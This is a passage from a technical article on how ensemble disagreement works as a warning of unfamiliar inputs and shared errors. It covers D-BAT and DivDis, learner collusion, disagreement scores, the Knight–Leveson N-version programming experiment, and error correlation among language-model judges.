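If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two members give to "cow", the penalty for an unlabelled photograph is

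$$-\ln\left[\,p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\,\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that the members disagree when each samples an answer from its own predicted probabilities. A second member that also used the background would give the cow on sand a 5% probability of being a cow, for a penalty of 2.35. One that used the animal's shape might give it 95%, for a penalty of 0.10. Both rules fit the labels, so the penalty favours the one based on shape. The members then disagree about a new cow on sand, which provides the warning the ordinary ensemble lacked.

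Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this result for two features that predict the label equally well. If the first member uses only one of them, the best second member uses only the other. The proof requires unlabelled inputs in which the features conflict.

DivDis trains all its members at once, as heads on a shared trunk, to give independent answers rather than opposite ones. Lee and colleagues point out that two heads can disagree about everything while using the same feature, if one reverses the other's answers. DivDis therefore penalises mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common in the unlabelled set, a shape head and a background head agree on half of them, and neither answer reveals anything about the other. Two background heads would share one bit of information,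 and so would a background head and its reverse. A second penalty keeps each head's overall share of "cow" answers near an expected figure, so that no head can call everything a cow.

DivDis then uses labels for a few inputs on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. A warning based on disagreement requires keeping both heads. A training step takes roughly twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, since it processes unlabelled inputs as well as labelled ones.

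### Results and later tests

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which all the labelled waterbirds appeared over water and all the landbirds over land. In the group of birds where it was least accurate, the selected head was right 82.4% of the time. The corresponding figure for an ordinary two-member ensemble was 34.8%. Choosing the better member in the same way raised this only to 36.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from training the heads to differ.

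Pagliardini and colleagues used images that stacked a digit on a photograph of a car or truck. On similar images, every network of Shah and colleagues had relied on the digit. When the digit no longer indicated the class, an ordinary network was right half the time, no better than guessing. The better D-BAT member was right 73.3% of the time when the unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images, but only 58.0% of the time when the unlabelled images used photographs of other things, such as frogs and cats.

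They also tested D-BAT as a warning of unfamiliar inputs. They trained ensembles of four models on five categories of small photographs, then showed them photographs from unfamiliar categories. Ordinary ensembles often gave one category more than 90% probability, while the highest probability from D-BAT ensembles was usually below 70%. D-BAT reduced accuracy on the familiar categories only from 92% to 91.2%. But it had an advantage, because its unlabelled set contained photographs from five further categories.

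Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of unlabelled inputs. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that D-BAT works best when the two features always conflict in the unlabelled set, and DivDis when all combinations of the features are equally common. Away from its best mixture, a method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. With an even mixture, for example, D-BAT also penalises members for agreeing about ordinary cows on grass. Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on standard tests.

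Training more than two members to disagree brought no meaningful improvement. Benoit and colleagues prove that a large set of members can disagree as much as required, with every pair agreeing on at most half of the unlabelled inputs, while no member does better than guessing. Their experiments measured the accuracy of the best member, which is a stricter test than a warning system needs, because a second member can be wrong about the cow on sand as long as it differs from the first.

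Pagliardini and colleagues warn that the second member can differ without learning a new feature when telling the unlabelled inputs from the labelled ones is easier than learning another feature. If all the unlabelled photographs were taken at dusk, the second member could use the background by day and reverse its answer at dusk. This would satisfy the penalty, but both members would still mistake a cow on sand for a camel in daylight.

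Builders without a suitable unlabelled set have tried substitutes. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs a random 30% of the training images and trains the heads to differ on those. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) uses an unlabelled collection that already contains outliers and gives each head a different bias towards it. Blurring a photo of a cow on grass leaves the grass in place, so blurring may help with degraded images without exposing the background shortcut.

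In Rubinstein and colleagues' ImageNet test, disagreement scored 0.939 with either DivDis or D-BAT, above every ordinary ensemble, and accuracy was only about 0.2 points lower than a single network's. Both methods compare every pair of members, so five members need 10 comparisons and fifty need 1,225. Rubinstein and colleagues instead compare one random pair at each step, and they replace the unlabelled set with hard training examples. Their method scored 0.941, but accuracy dropped from 85.4% to 82.9%. The version best at detecting corrupted images classified only 1% of familiar photographs correctly, so it would need a separate classifier to supply the answers.

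### False diversity and lost accuracy

It might seem simpler to train all the members together to minimise the error of their average prediction. Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, explain why this goes wrong. The ambiguity decomposition subtracts the members' spread from their average error, so joint training rewards spread. Jeffares and colleagues put an adjustable weight β on that reward:

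$$L_\beta = \text{average error of members} - \beta \times \text{spread}$$

At β = 0 the members train independently, and at β = 1 they train jointly. Suppose the truth is 10 and two members both predict it correctly. If one moves to 5 and the other to 15, their average squared error rises from 0 to 25, and so does their spread. The loss is the error minus β times the spread, so the move raises the loss by 2.5 at β = 0.9 and leaves it unchanged at β = 1. Above 1, the loss falls without limit as the members move further apart. The members can therefore appear diverse by adding biases that cancel in the average, which Jeffares and colleagues call learner collusion.

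In the simplest kind of collusion, jointly trained members appear diverse because each has a constant offset from the ensemble average, and these offsets cancel when the predictions are averaged. Removing the offsets left the ensemble's predictions unchanged but typically removed about half of the apparent diversity. Dropping a few members at random also damaged jointly trained ensembles much more than independently trained ones, because the remaining biases no longer cancelled. On ImageNet, joint training lowered the accuracy of five ResNet-18 networks from 68.1% to 62.7%, and that of three DenseNet networks from 70.6% to 60.8%.

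Constant offsets are useless as a warning because they separate the members on familiar inputs too. D-BAT and DivDis penalize collusion on the labelled examples, since each member must fit the labels by itself.

Even genuine diversity can reduce accuracy. Abe and colleagues tested four ways of rewarding ensemble members during training for disagreeing on the labelled examples. The rewards improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large ones and made no significant difference to another 29%. Large networks are confident and correct on most inputs, so making them disagree usually has no benefit. The rewards increased disagreement most on inputs that an ordinary ensemble would usually have classified correctly.

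### Different data and instruments

An ensemble can expose a faulty thermometer only if some members are fitted to readings from another one. If three curves are fitted to readings from the garden thermometer and two to readings from an accurate one, the two groups will differ by about two degrees at every hour. Removing constant offsets is a sensible check for collusion, but here it would remove the evidence of the fault.

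A skin-lesion classifier trained at a clinic that photographs lesions before marking them with ink cannot learn to rely on the ink. A second sensor can also supply information missing from the first. For example, a floor sensor could detect a slippery floor that a robot's camera cannot tell from a dry one. Similarly, aircraft designers have long fitted instruments that use different physical principles to measure speed or altitude.

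A new data source does not guarantee independent errors. Two thermometers on the same sunny wall, for example, will both read too high. Littlewood and colleagues warn that using different instruments makes the sensors less likely to fail together but does not prove that the software processing their signals has independent faults.

Separation has drawbacks beyond the extra equipment and labelling. Airbus used separately developed software in the A320's flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping development teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Such a mistake would mislead every team, just as a wrong labelling instruction misleads every annotator who follows it.

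| What differs | Shared errors it can reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds of heads on one trunk | Errors that arise in the heads | Little more than one network |
| Seeds of separate networks | Errors that depend on starting weights or the order of examples | One training run per member |
| Subsets of the data | Errors that depend on a few examples | One run per member, each with less data |
| Fixed random functions | Agreement on unfamiliar inputs caused by too little random variation | An untrained network per member, and a scale to choose |
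| Settings or architecture | Errors caused by the training method or network design | Tuning for each version |
| Answers to unlabelled inputs | Shortcuts, if the unlabelled inputs contain conflicting features | Suitable inputs, extra training and sometimes accuracy |
| Data sources or instruments | Wrong labels, missing cases and information absent from the input | New data, labels or equipment |

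## Measuring disagreement and testing it on unfamiliar inputs

However the members are made to differ, the ensemble gives a warning when a score for how much they disagree on an input passes a threshold. Researchers use several such scores, which can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. Researchers also dispute whether any of these scores detects unfamiliar inputs better than a single network's own probabilities do.

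### Three measures of disagreement

The simplest score is the vote split, the share of members whose top answer differs from the majority's. It requires only the answers, so it also works for models that give no probabilities.

Variance accounts for the size of the differences between members' predictions. For numerical predictions, it is the members' average squared distance from their mean. For a classifier, it is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes.

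Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here p_m is the list of probabilities from member m, p̄ is the average of all M lists, and H is entropy. This is the disagreement term from the example of the two groups of doctors, and some papers call it the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is called mutual information because it is the average amount of information that a member's identity gives about the answer, when the member is picked at random and the answer is drawn from that member's probabilities.

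Suppose two members have to decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. The table gives four possible pairs of predictions, with entropy in bits:

| Probability of "cat" from each member | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance | Top answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | tied |
| 99% and 1% | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.48 | differ |
| 51% and 49% | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | differ |
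| 99% and 60% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.08 | same |

In the first two rows the average prediction is an even split, so the total uncertainty is one bit in both. In the first row, all of it comes from uncertainty in the individual members' predictions. In the second row, each member's prediction is nearly certain, and 0.92 of the one bit comes from disagreement between members.

The last two rows show that the choice of score can reverse the ranking. The vote split ranks the third row above the fourth. It treats 51% and 49% as complete disagreement, although the predictions are almost identical, and 99% and 60% as full agreement, although one member is far more confident. Variance and mutual information rank the fourth row higher because they reflect the difference in confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) points out the same limitation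 in a related score based only on top answers, which is zero whenever all members favour the same class, however much their confidence varies.

If the members predict numbers and each also estimates the variance of the noise, the total variance splits similarly into the average noise variance plus the variance between the members' predictions. If two members predict 12 and 16 degrees and both estimate a noise variance of 1, the total is 1 + 4 = 5.

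Mutual information has two upper limits. The first is the logarithm of the number of members, which is 1 bit for two members and 2.3 bits for five, even in a task with a thousand classes where total entropy can reach 10 bits. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026), a position paper, argues that this limit makes mutual information a poor detector, because the score stops rising once it is near the maximum. But the score gets that high only when nearly every member is certain of a different answer. The second limit matters more often. It is the largest possible entropy minus the members' average entropy, so mutual information stays low when all the members are very unsure. With two classes, if every member gives one class 60% and the other 40%, mutual information is at most 0.03 bits, even when the members favour different classes.

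A single score also doesn't show which answers are in dispute. In an example from *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a model graded the severity of two cases whose true grade was 3. Mutual information was 0.024 for the case it graded 0 and 0.027 for the case it graded 2. The first mistake is far more dangerous, but its score was slightly lower.

### Setting a threshold and testing it

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, treats both flagging unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer as comparing a score with a threshold. The threshold should come from data, because the typical spread among members depends on how the builder trained them. Heiss and colleagues list batch size, learning rate and several other settings that change the spread, and note that builders usually choose these settings without considering disagreement. The builder therefore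 has to set the threshold again after every retraining.

A test can go as follows:

1. Collect familiar inputs that played no part in training, and split them into two halves. Training inputs are unsuitable because the members have already fitted their labels and will agree on them unusually often.
2. Choose a false-alarm rate, such as 5%. Calculate the score for every input in the first half and set the threshold at the value that 5% of them exceed.
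3. Count the alarms in the second half, to check the false-alarm rate on inputs that did not determine the threshold.
4. Change the inputs in known ways and in steps of increasing severity, for example with five levels of blur. Record the detection rate, the share of inputs that set off the alarm, at each level.
5. At each level, use correct labels to measure how well the score ranks errors. A common measure is the chance that a random wrong prediction has a higher score than a random correct one, which is 50% for a useless score.
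6. Repeat everything with a single member's entropy as the score. If that does as well, the extra members have not improved the warning.

Small samples make the false-alarm rate unreliable. With 1,000 familiar inputs in each half, the second half will usually show a rate between about 3% and 7%. With 100 in each half, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 11%. The right rate also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, an alarm with a 60% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate will go off for 60 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones.

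The test should record detection and ranking separately because an unfamiliar input can still receive a correct answer. It should also include harmless changes, such as the new lighting in the slippery-floor experiment, since alarms on those are false alarms too.

A good result on one obvious shift is weak evidence, because detection varies widely between shifts. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five networks on 200 ImageNet categories and tested them on nine collections of unfamiliar images. Their main measure, called the failure rate here, is the share of one group (familiar or unfamiliar) that is misclassified when the threshold is set to classify 95% of the other group correctly. A score that could not separate the two groups would have a failure rate of 95%.

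When the score was the entropy of the average prediction, the failure rate was 32% for frames from colonoscopy videos, 45% for textures and 81% for ImageNet categories that resembled the familiar ones. The same five networks produced all three rates, so someone who tested them only on colonoscopy frames would have greatly overestimated how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. A person also can't tell which shifts will be easy. Images of random noise look nothing like photographs, but the failure rate on them was 66%. The failure rate on noise also varied greatly with the seed, averaging 65% for single networks with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

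A researcher who tries several disagreement scores and keeps the one that works best on a given shift can no longer use that shift to test the score fairly. The final measurement has to come from shifts that had no influence on the choice.

### The early success of deep ensembles

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) did much to popularize deep ensembles. The researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. As they added networks to the ensemble, the entropy of its average prediction stayed low on digits and rose on letters. The main alternative method, which gets several predictions from one network by switching off random units, still gave highly confident predictions for some of the letters. Ensembles trained on house numbers also gave more uncertain predictions for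 pictures of objects, and ensembles trained on pictures of dogs did the same for photographs of other things.

They also tested the score as a filter. On a mixture of digits and letters, they kept only predictions above a chosen confidence and measured how many were correct. The rival method still made many mistakes at high confidence, and the ensembles made considerably fewer.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) later compared a large set of methods on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and found that ensembles were less overconfident than the alternatives. Both studies are good evidence for averaging the members' predictions, but weaker evidence about disagreement. The entropy of an average prediction combines disagreement with each member's own uncertainty, as in the first two rows of the table, so a rise in either one would have produced the result on letters.

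Lakshminarayanan and colleagues examined disagreement separately, but only by inspecting examples. The networks disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit and agreed most about the letter I, which resembles a 1. Every I is an unfamiliar input to a digit classifier, so the letters they used to demonstrate the method included cases in which disagreement gives no warning.

### Disagreement among equally unsure members

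In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), whose group later compared 1,477 mixed ensembles, separated the two components. They measured a member's own uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities, which is zero when the member is fully certain. With this measure, the uncertainty of the average prediction is exactly the variance between members plus the members' average uncertainty. In the 99% and 1% example, the total of 0.50 is 0.48 of variance plus 0.02 of average uncertainty.

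If disagreement provides information about unfamiliarity that the members' individual uncertainty doesn't, it should be higher on shifted inputs than on familiar ones even when the members are individually just as unsure about both. Abe and colleagues tested this on ten ensembles trained on small photographs and three trained on ImageNet. The shifted data included newly collected photographs of the same categories, photographs from another source, and images with added fog, blur or noise.

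Average disagreement was higher on the shifted data, as the usual account predicts. But among inputs with the same average member uncertainty, the difference almost vanished. It was about 1% in the main examples, and in many other cases randomly reshuffling the familiar and shifted inputs produced differences just as large.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose disagreement averages 0.20 on inputs that leave the members individually unsure and 0.01 on all others. If 10% of familiar inputs and 40% of shifted inputs leave them unsure, average disagreement is 0.029 on familiar data and 0.086 on shifted data. It roughly triples because more inputs fall into the unsure group. Disagreement here gives no information about the shift beyond what the members' individual uncertainty already provides.

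To show what they had expected to find, Abe and colleagues ran the same comparison on a Gaussian process. They gave it 25 training points between 0 and 5, with noise of variance sin²(x) + 0.01, and tested it from −5 to 5. The noise is equally strong at 2 and −2, but only 2 lies within the training range. When points with the same noise level were compared, the model's uncertainty about the curve was much higher on the side without data.

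The contrast shows that the comparison can detect a real difference. But this was a favourable case, because the model had the noise formula and its assumptions about the curve were correct. It also had no data at all in the gap, whereas the shifted photographs still showed familiar categories. Some of the most severe corruptions, such as heavy noise with one architecture, produced a clear increase in the ensembles, but not consistently across models and types of damage.

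The variance between members equals the reduction in squared error from averaging their probabilities, a result known as the ambiguity decomposition. Abe and colleagues compared this gain, input by input, with the gain from replacing one small network with a larger one. The two gains had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar photographs and 0.76 on shifted ones. Members therefore tended to disagree more on inputs where a larger network would do better. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) derives a similar result for a simplified type of network. In such networks, the variance between members measures how much predictions would change if the model were larger, and it matches a standard definition of uncertainty only under special assumptions.

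### Entirely new categories

Abe and colleagues' shifts mostly kept the original categories. Xia and Bouganis tested images that belong to none of them, where every possible answer is wrong. Mutual information was the worst score they tried:

| Score | Average failure rate, nine collections | Failure rate, nature photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 79% | 90% |
| Entropy of a single network | 62% | 59% |
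| Entropy of the average prediction | 58% | 57% |
| Average entropy of the members | 57% | 52% |
| Average energy of the members | 43% | 40% |

Energy is a score calculated from a network's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. The ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than one network did, with either entropy or energy as the score. Xia and Bouganis explain that each member is an imperfect detector, the members make different mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels some of those mistakes. Their explanation does not invoke disagreement.

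They attribute the failure of mutual information to the ceiling described above. Each member's predictions tended to have high entropy on the new images, which limited how much the members could disagree. This limit was tighter where the members' own entropy worked better as a warning.

ImageNet-O, the exception among the nine collections, supports this explanation. It consists of unfamiliar images selected because a trained network was confident about them, and mutual information was the best of the scores on these images. When members are individually confident, their own entropy gives little warning, but they can still contradict one another.

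Other results look more favourable. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), a deep ensemble's mutual information was 3.2 times as high on unfamiliar photographs as on familiar ones. Abe and colleagues found a similar rise before they matched inputs by member uncertainty, so this result doesn't settle whether disagreement adds anything. Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information detected unfamiliar inputs better than two other measures of disagreement, although the score based on top answers did better for choosing examples to label. These findings help in choosing a measure of disagreement, but they don't contradict Xia and Bouganis, who compared disagreement with the members' own uncertainty.

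The benchmark in *probly* is harder to reconcile with the failure on nature photographs. With the full ImageNet as the familiar data, a deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty clearly outperformed a single network at detecting textures and nature photographs. For deciding which predictions to reject as probably wrong, the single network was highly competitive. The studies used different familiar categories. A single network also has no disagreement to measure, so the result depends on which of its outputs is compared with the ensemble's uncertainty as well. Users cannot assume that either result will hold on a new task.

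### What the spread estimates

A separate line of work asks whether the spread is a sound estimate of uncertainty in the first place. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* approaches this as a frequentist would, by considering how much a prediction would change if the training data had been a different sample. Its method is to give every training example a random weight, repeat this several times, and train a group of networks from different seeds on each reweighted dataset. The mutual information among all the networks then splits into two parts:

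$$I_{\text{total}} = I_{\text{data}} + I_{\text{seeds}}$$

The seed part is the average disagreement within a group. The data part is the disagreement between the groups' average predictions.

The data part was smaller than the seed part in all four tasks, at about 21% of its size for small photographs, 42% for news articles, 50% for ImageNet and 55% for skin lesions. The seeds therefore accounted for roughly 65% to 83% of the total. An ordinary deep ensemble, trained on the original data, reproduced most of the seed part and ranked inputs in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96.

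On this evidence, an ensemble that varies only the seed includes the larger part of the uncertainty, and adding resampled data would raise the total by roughly a fifth to a half. The paper also proves that the reweighting estimate approaches the result of a full Bayesian calculation as data accumulate.

That proof assumes that the model can represent the true rule and that the data determine its weights uniquely. Neither is likely for a neural network, as the paper acknowledges. If the data did determine the weights, the seed would make no difference, so the theorem gives least support to the seed's contribution to the spread, which turned out to be the largest. The first assumption also excludes the errors that members share because their model can't represent the true rule. The measurements come from ordinary test sets, so they show what the spread contains on familiar inputs but not how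 it behaves on unfamiliar ones.

### Near the training data and away from it

The studies of classifiers compare disagreement with the uncertainty in each member's own probabilities. Many models that predict the result of an action output a prediction without probabilities, so disagreement may be the only warning of this kind. Vakalis (2026) tested disagreement on such world models for a simulated running robot in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*.

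The five predictors in the main ensemble shared one fixed image network. When the robot's actions came from a controller trained for the task, which kept it near the predictors' training data, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with prediction error. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.080. Disagreement therefore gave almost no guidance about errors in unfamiliar situations, where people most want a warning.

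Vakalis then changed the starting situations and the later actions separately, in four steps each. The ranking became worse as either changed further, so the failure was not limited to completely random movement.

Two other kinds of world model did better. Over a grid of smaller and larger departures, disagreement among three separately trained models had a rank correlation with error of 0.776 for one kind and 0.417 for the other. These figures combine all the departures. If error and disagreement both rise with distance from the training data, a combined correlation can be high even when disagreement cannot rank the distant inputs among themselves, so calculating the correlation at each level of severity as well is safer.

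One possible remedy is to combine disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. Vakalis found that an equal mixture of the two raised the correlation by 0.024 for the first ensemble, but the same mixture lowered it by 0.020 and 0.028 for the other two kinds of model. These losses are small but consistent, and they suggest that a correction should not be adopted just because it helped one ensemble.

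All these results come from one simulated task, and a rank correlation does not measure whether the spread is the right size. The study therefore shows only that a good result near the data does not guarantee one elsewhere, not that disagreement generally fails away from the data.

### What each side has shown

Proponents of deep ensembles have shown that averaging several networks makes predictions more accurate and less overconfident, and that the networks disagree more on average when the data change. Critics accept both findings but argue that, for image classifiers, the members' own uncertainty already provides most of the warning of unfamiliar inputs. Abe and colleagues conclude that a larger single network could provide the same benefits, although they still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve predictions.

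Disagreement may still be useful despite the critics' results. It did best on images selected to make a network overconfident, and users are least likely to catch confident wrong answers by other means. The critics' results also concern networks that output probabilities. If a robot plans with numerical predictions that have no probabilities attached, it can't use the entropy of each member's prediction instead of disagreement.

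Users can easily repeat Abe and colleagues' comparison on their own ensemble by grouping test inputs by the members' average entropy and, within each group, comparing disagreement on familiar and shifted inputs. If disagreement is no higher on the shifted inputs, average entropy will detect that shift about as well, and one network may be enough. If disagreement is clearly higher on the shifted inputs even when the members are individually confident, it provides a warning that no single member gives.

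## Measuring how often members are wrong together

Anyone with labelled cases can count how often members are wrong on the same case by running every member on every case and recording which ones are wrong. Comparing disagreement on familiar and shifted inputs doesn't provide this count. Choosing a baseline for the count is harder, because members that err independently will still sometimes be wrong on the same case.

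### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson published the best-known count of this kind in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

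Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its values differed.

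The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. To work out how often independent programs would fail together, write pᵢ for the failure rate of program i. The chances that no program fails on an input, that exactly one fails, and that two or more fail are

$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j), \qquad P_{more} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

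If K is the number of inputs, out of n, on which at least two programs fail, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{more}}{\sqrt{nP_{more}(1-P_{more})}}$$

The statistic z measures how many standard deviations K lies above its expected value. If the programs failed independently, K would be about 126, with a standard deviation of about 11. (Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives 127, based on the published failure rates.) The actual count was 1,255, so z was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. The failure rates also imply less than one input on which three or more independent programs would fail, but there were 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

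Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular Irvine program failed on every one of those inputs too. The students need not have copied from one another for this to happen. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in how hard the inputs are can be enough to produce more shared failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently.

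Knight and Leveson describe two of the shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision, so these four programs failed in borderline cases. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line.

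Knowing that programs share a fault does not show how often they fail on the same input, so joint failures have to be counted. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. The missing 180-degree case caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of the inputs where the second did.

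### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of running several versions of a program and taking a vote, repeatedly criticised the experiment, as did three of his former students. They argued that the students in the experiment had worked casually, that 200 tests were too few and that the task was too small to allow real diversity. Avizienis conjectured that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also said that their own experiments had given different results.

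Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the programmers had already done their own testing and that the 200 tests only determined which programs entered the study. Their programs were also much more reliable than those in an earlier UCLA study, whose programs failed on 27% of inputs, although they conceded that those inputs may have been chosen for difficulty. A later UCLA study reported few identical faults, but it reported neither failure rates nor a test of independence. Knight and Leveson had found that seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs can cause failures on the same inputs, so a low count of identical faults does not establish independence. They also pointed out that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ than the short specification in Knight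 and Leveson's study did.

The most persuasive evidence in the reply is a replication in which a NASA-led team, including one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The conjecture about a stricter process was still untested because nobody had compared two processes on the same task.

Voting greatly reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data, and they never concluded that it was useless. A majority vote among three programs failed on average about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 times in a million for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million.

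The 2026 repeat with AI-written programs, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had a similar outcome. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller when the points form a flat triangle. Changing the programming language did not prevent this mistake. In 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs written in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. However, more than half of all the failures came from one very poor program, which the other two programs in a group can easily outvote. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

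### From two error records to a joint error rate

The same comparison for two members of an ensemble needs only a small table. Suppose members A and B answer 1,000 labelled cases:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 875 | 25 |
| A wrong | 75 | 25 |

A errs on 10% of cases and B on 5%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.5% of cases, but A and B are both wrong on 2.5%. The error correlation ρ expresses this excess on a scale where 0 means independent. It is the ordinary correlation between the two error records, with 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, and it gives the joint error rate as

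$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If A's error rate is 10% and B's is 5%, the square root is 0.065. The joint error rate is 0.5% at ρ = 0 and about 2.5% at ρ = 0.3. It can't exceed B's error rate of 5%, so ρ can't exceed 0.69 for this pair.

The error correlation ρ cannot reach 1 when two members have different error rates. In the 1986 experiment, the Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed, but their ρ was only 0.59 because the Irvine program failed nearly three times as often overall. When errors are rare, a low ρ can also hide a large excess of joint failures. Another pair had a ρ of 0.22 but failed together 325 times, about 150 times as often as independence predicts. Reporting the joint error rate alongside ρ is therefore safer.

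The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of joint errors. With 25 joint errors in 1,000 cases, a 95% interval for the joint error rate runs from about 1.6% to 3.7%, or a ρ between roughly 0.17 and 0.49. A test with no joint errors in 1,000 cases shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3%.

If the task has more than two possible answers, the table needs one more number, because members that give different wrong answers still disagree. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a measure that takes this into account. They consider only the cases on which at least one member of a pair is wrong and split the share with the same wrong answer into two factors:

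$$P(\text{same wrong answer}) = P(\text{both wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer, given both wrong})$$

In the table, at least one member is wrong on 125 cases, and both are wrong on 25 of these, or 20%. If they give the same wrong answer on 20 of the 25, the second factor is 80% and the product is 16%. Disagreement would then give no warning in 16% of the cases where at least one member is wrong.

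### The effective number of members

For larger ensembles, researchers often convert the average correlation into an effective number of members. Suppose the errors of M members all have the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (M−1)ρ)/M. The average of m independent members would have a variance of σ²/m, and setting the two equal gives

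$$M_{eff} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

Three members with a correlation of 0.77 have an effective number of 3/2.54, or about 1.2. As the number of members M grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.39, adding members cannot raise it above 2.6.

The formula assumes equal error variances, equal correlations and equal weights. It also leaves out any constant error that the members share, because correlation measures only how errors vary around their means. If a faulty thermometer makes all five garden curves read two degrees high and their errors are otherwise independent, the formula still counts them as five independent members, even though comparing them cannot reveal the shared error.

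Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label was the majority verdict of 100 people. Error correlations between models ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. A method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave 2.16. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%.

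All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those pairs. On the other 22 their wrong answers differed, so comparing them would still have raised a warning. Of the 319 unanimous verdicts, 9.1% were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The effective number of independent judges, slightly more than two for this panel, does not accurately predict how often all the models are wrong. That many independent judges, each with the panel's average error rate of 32%, would all be wrong on about 8.6% of the pairs, but all nine models were wrong on only 5.1%.

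Some of these shared errors come from the labels. When people are split almost evenly over a sentence pair, siding with the minority is hardly a mistake. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Kohli attributes less than a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent voters to shared difficulty, but he measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. A sentence pair can be easy for people and hard for every model, so difficulty could account for much more of the gap.

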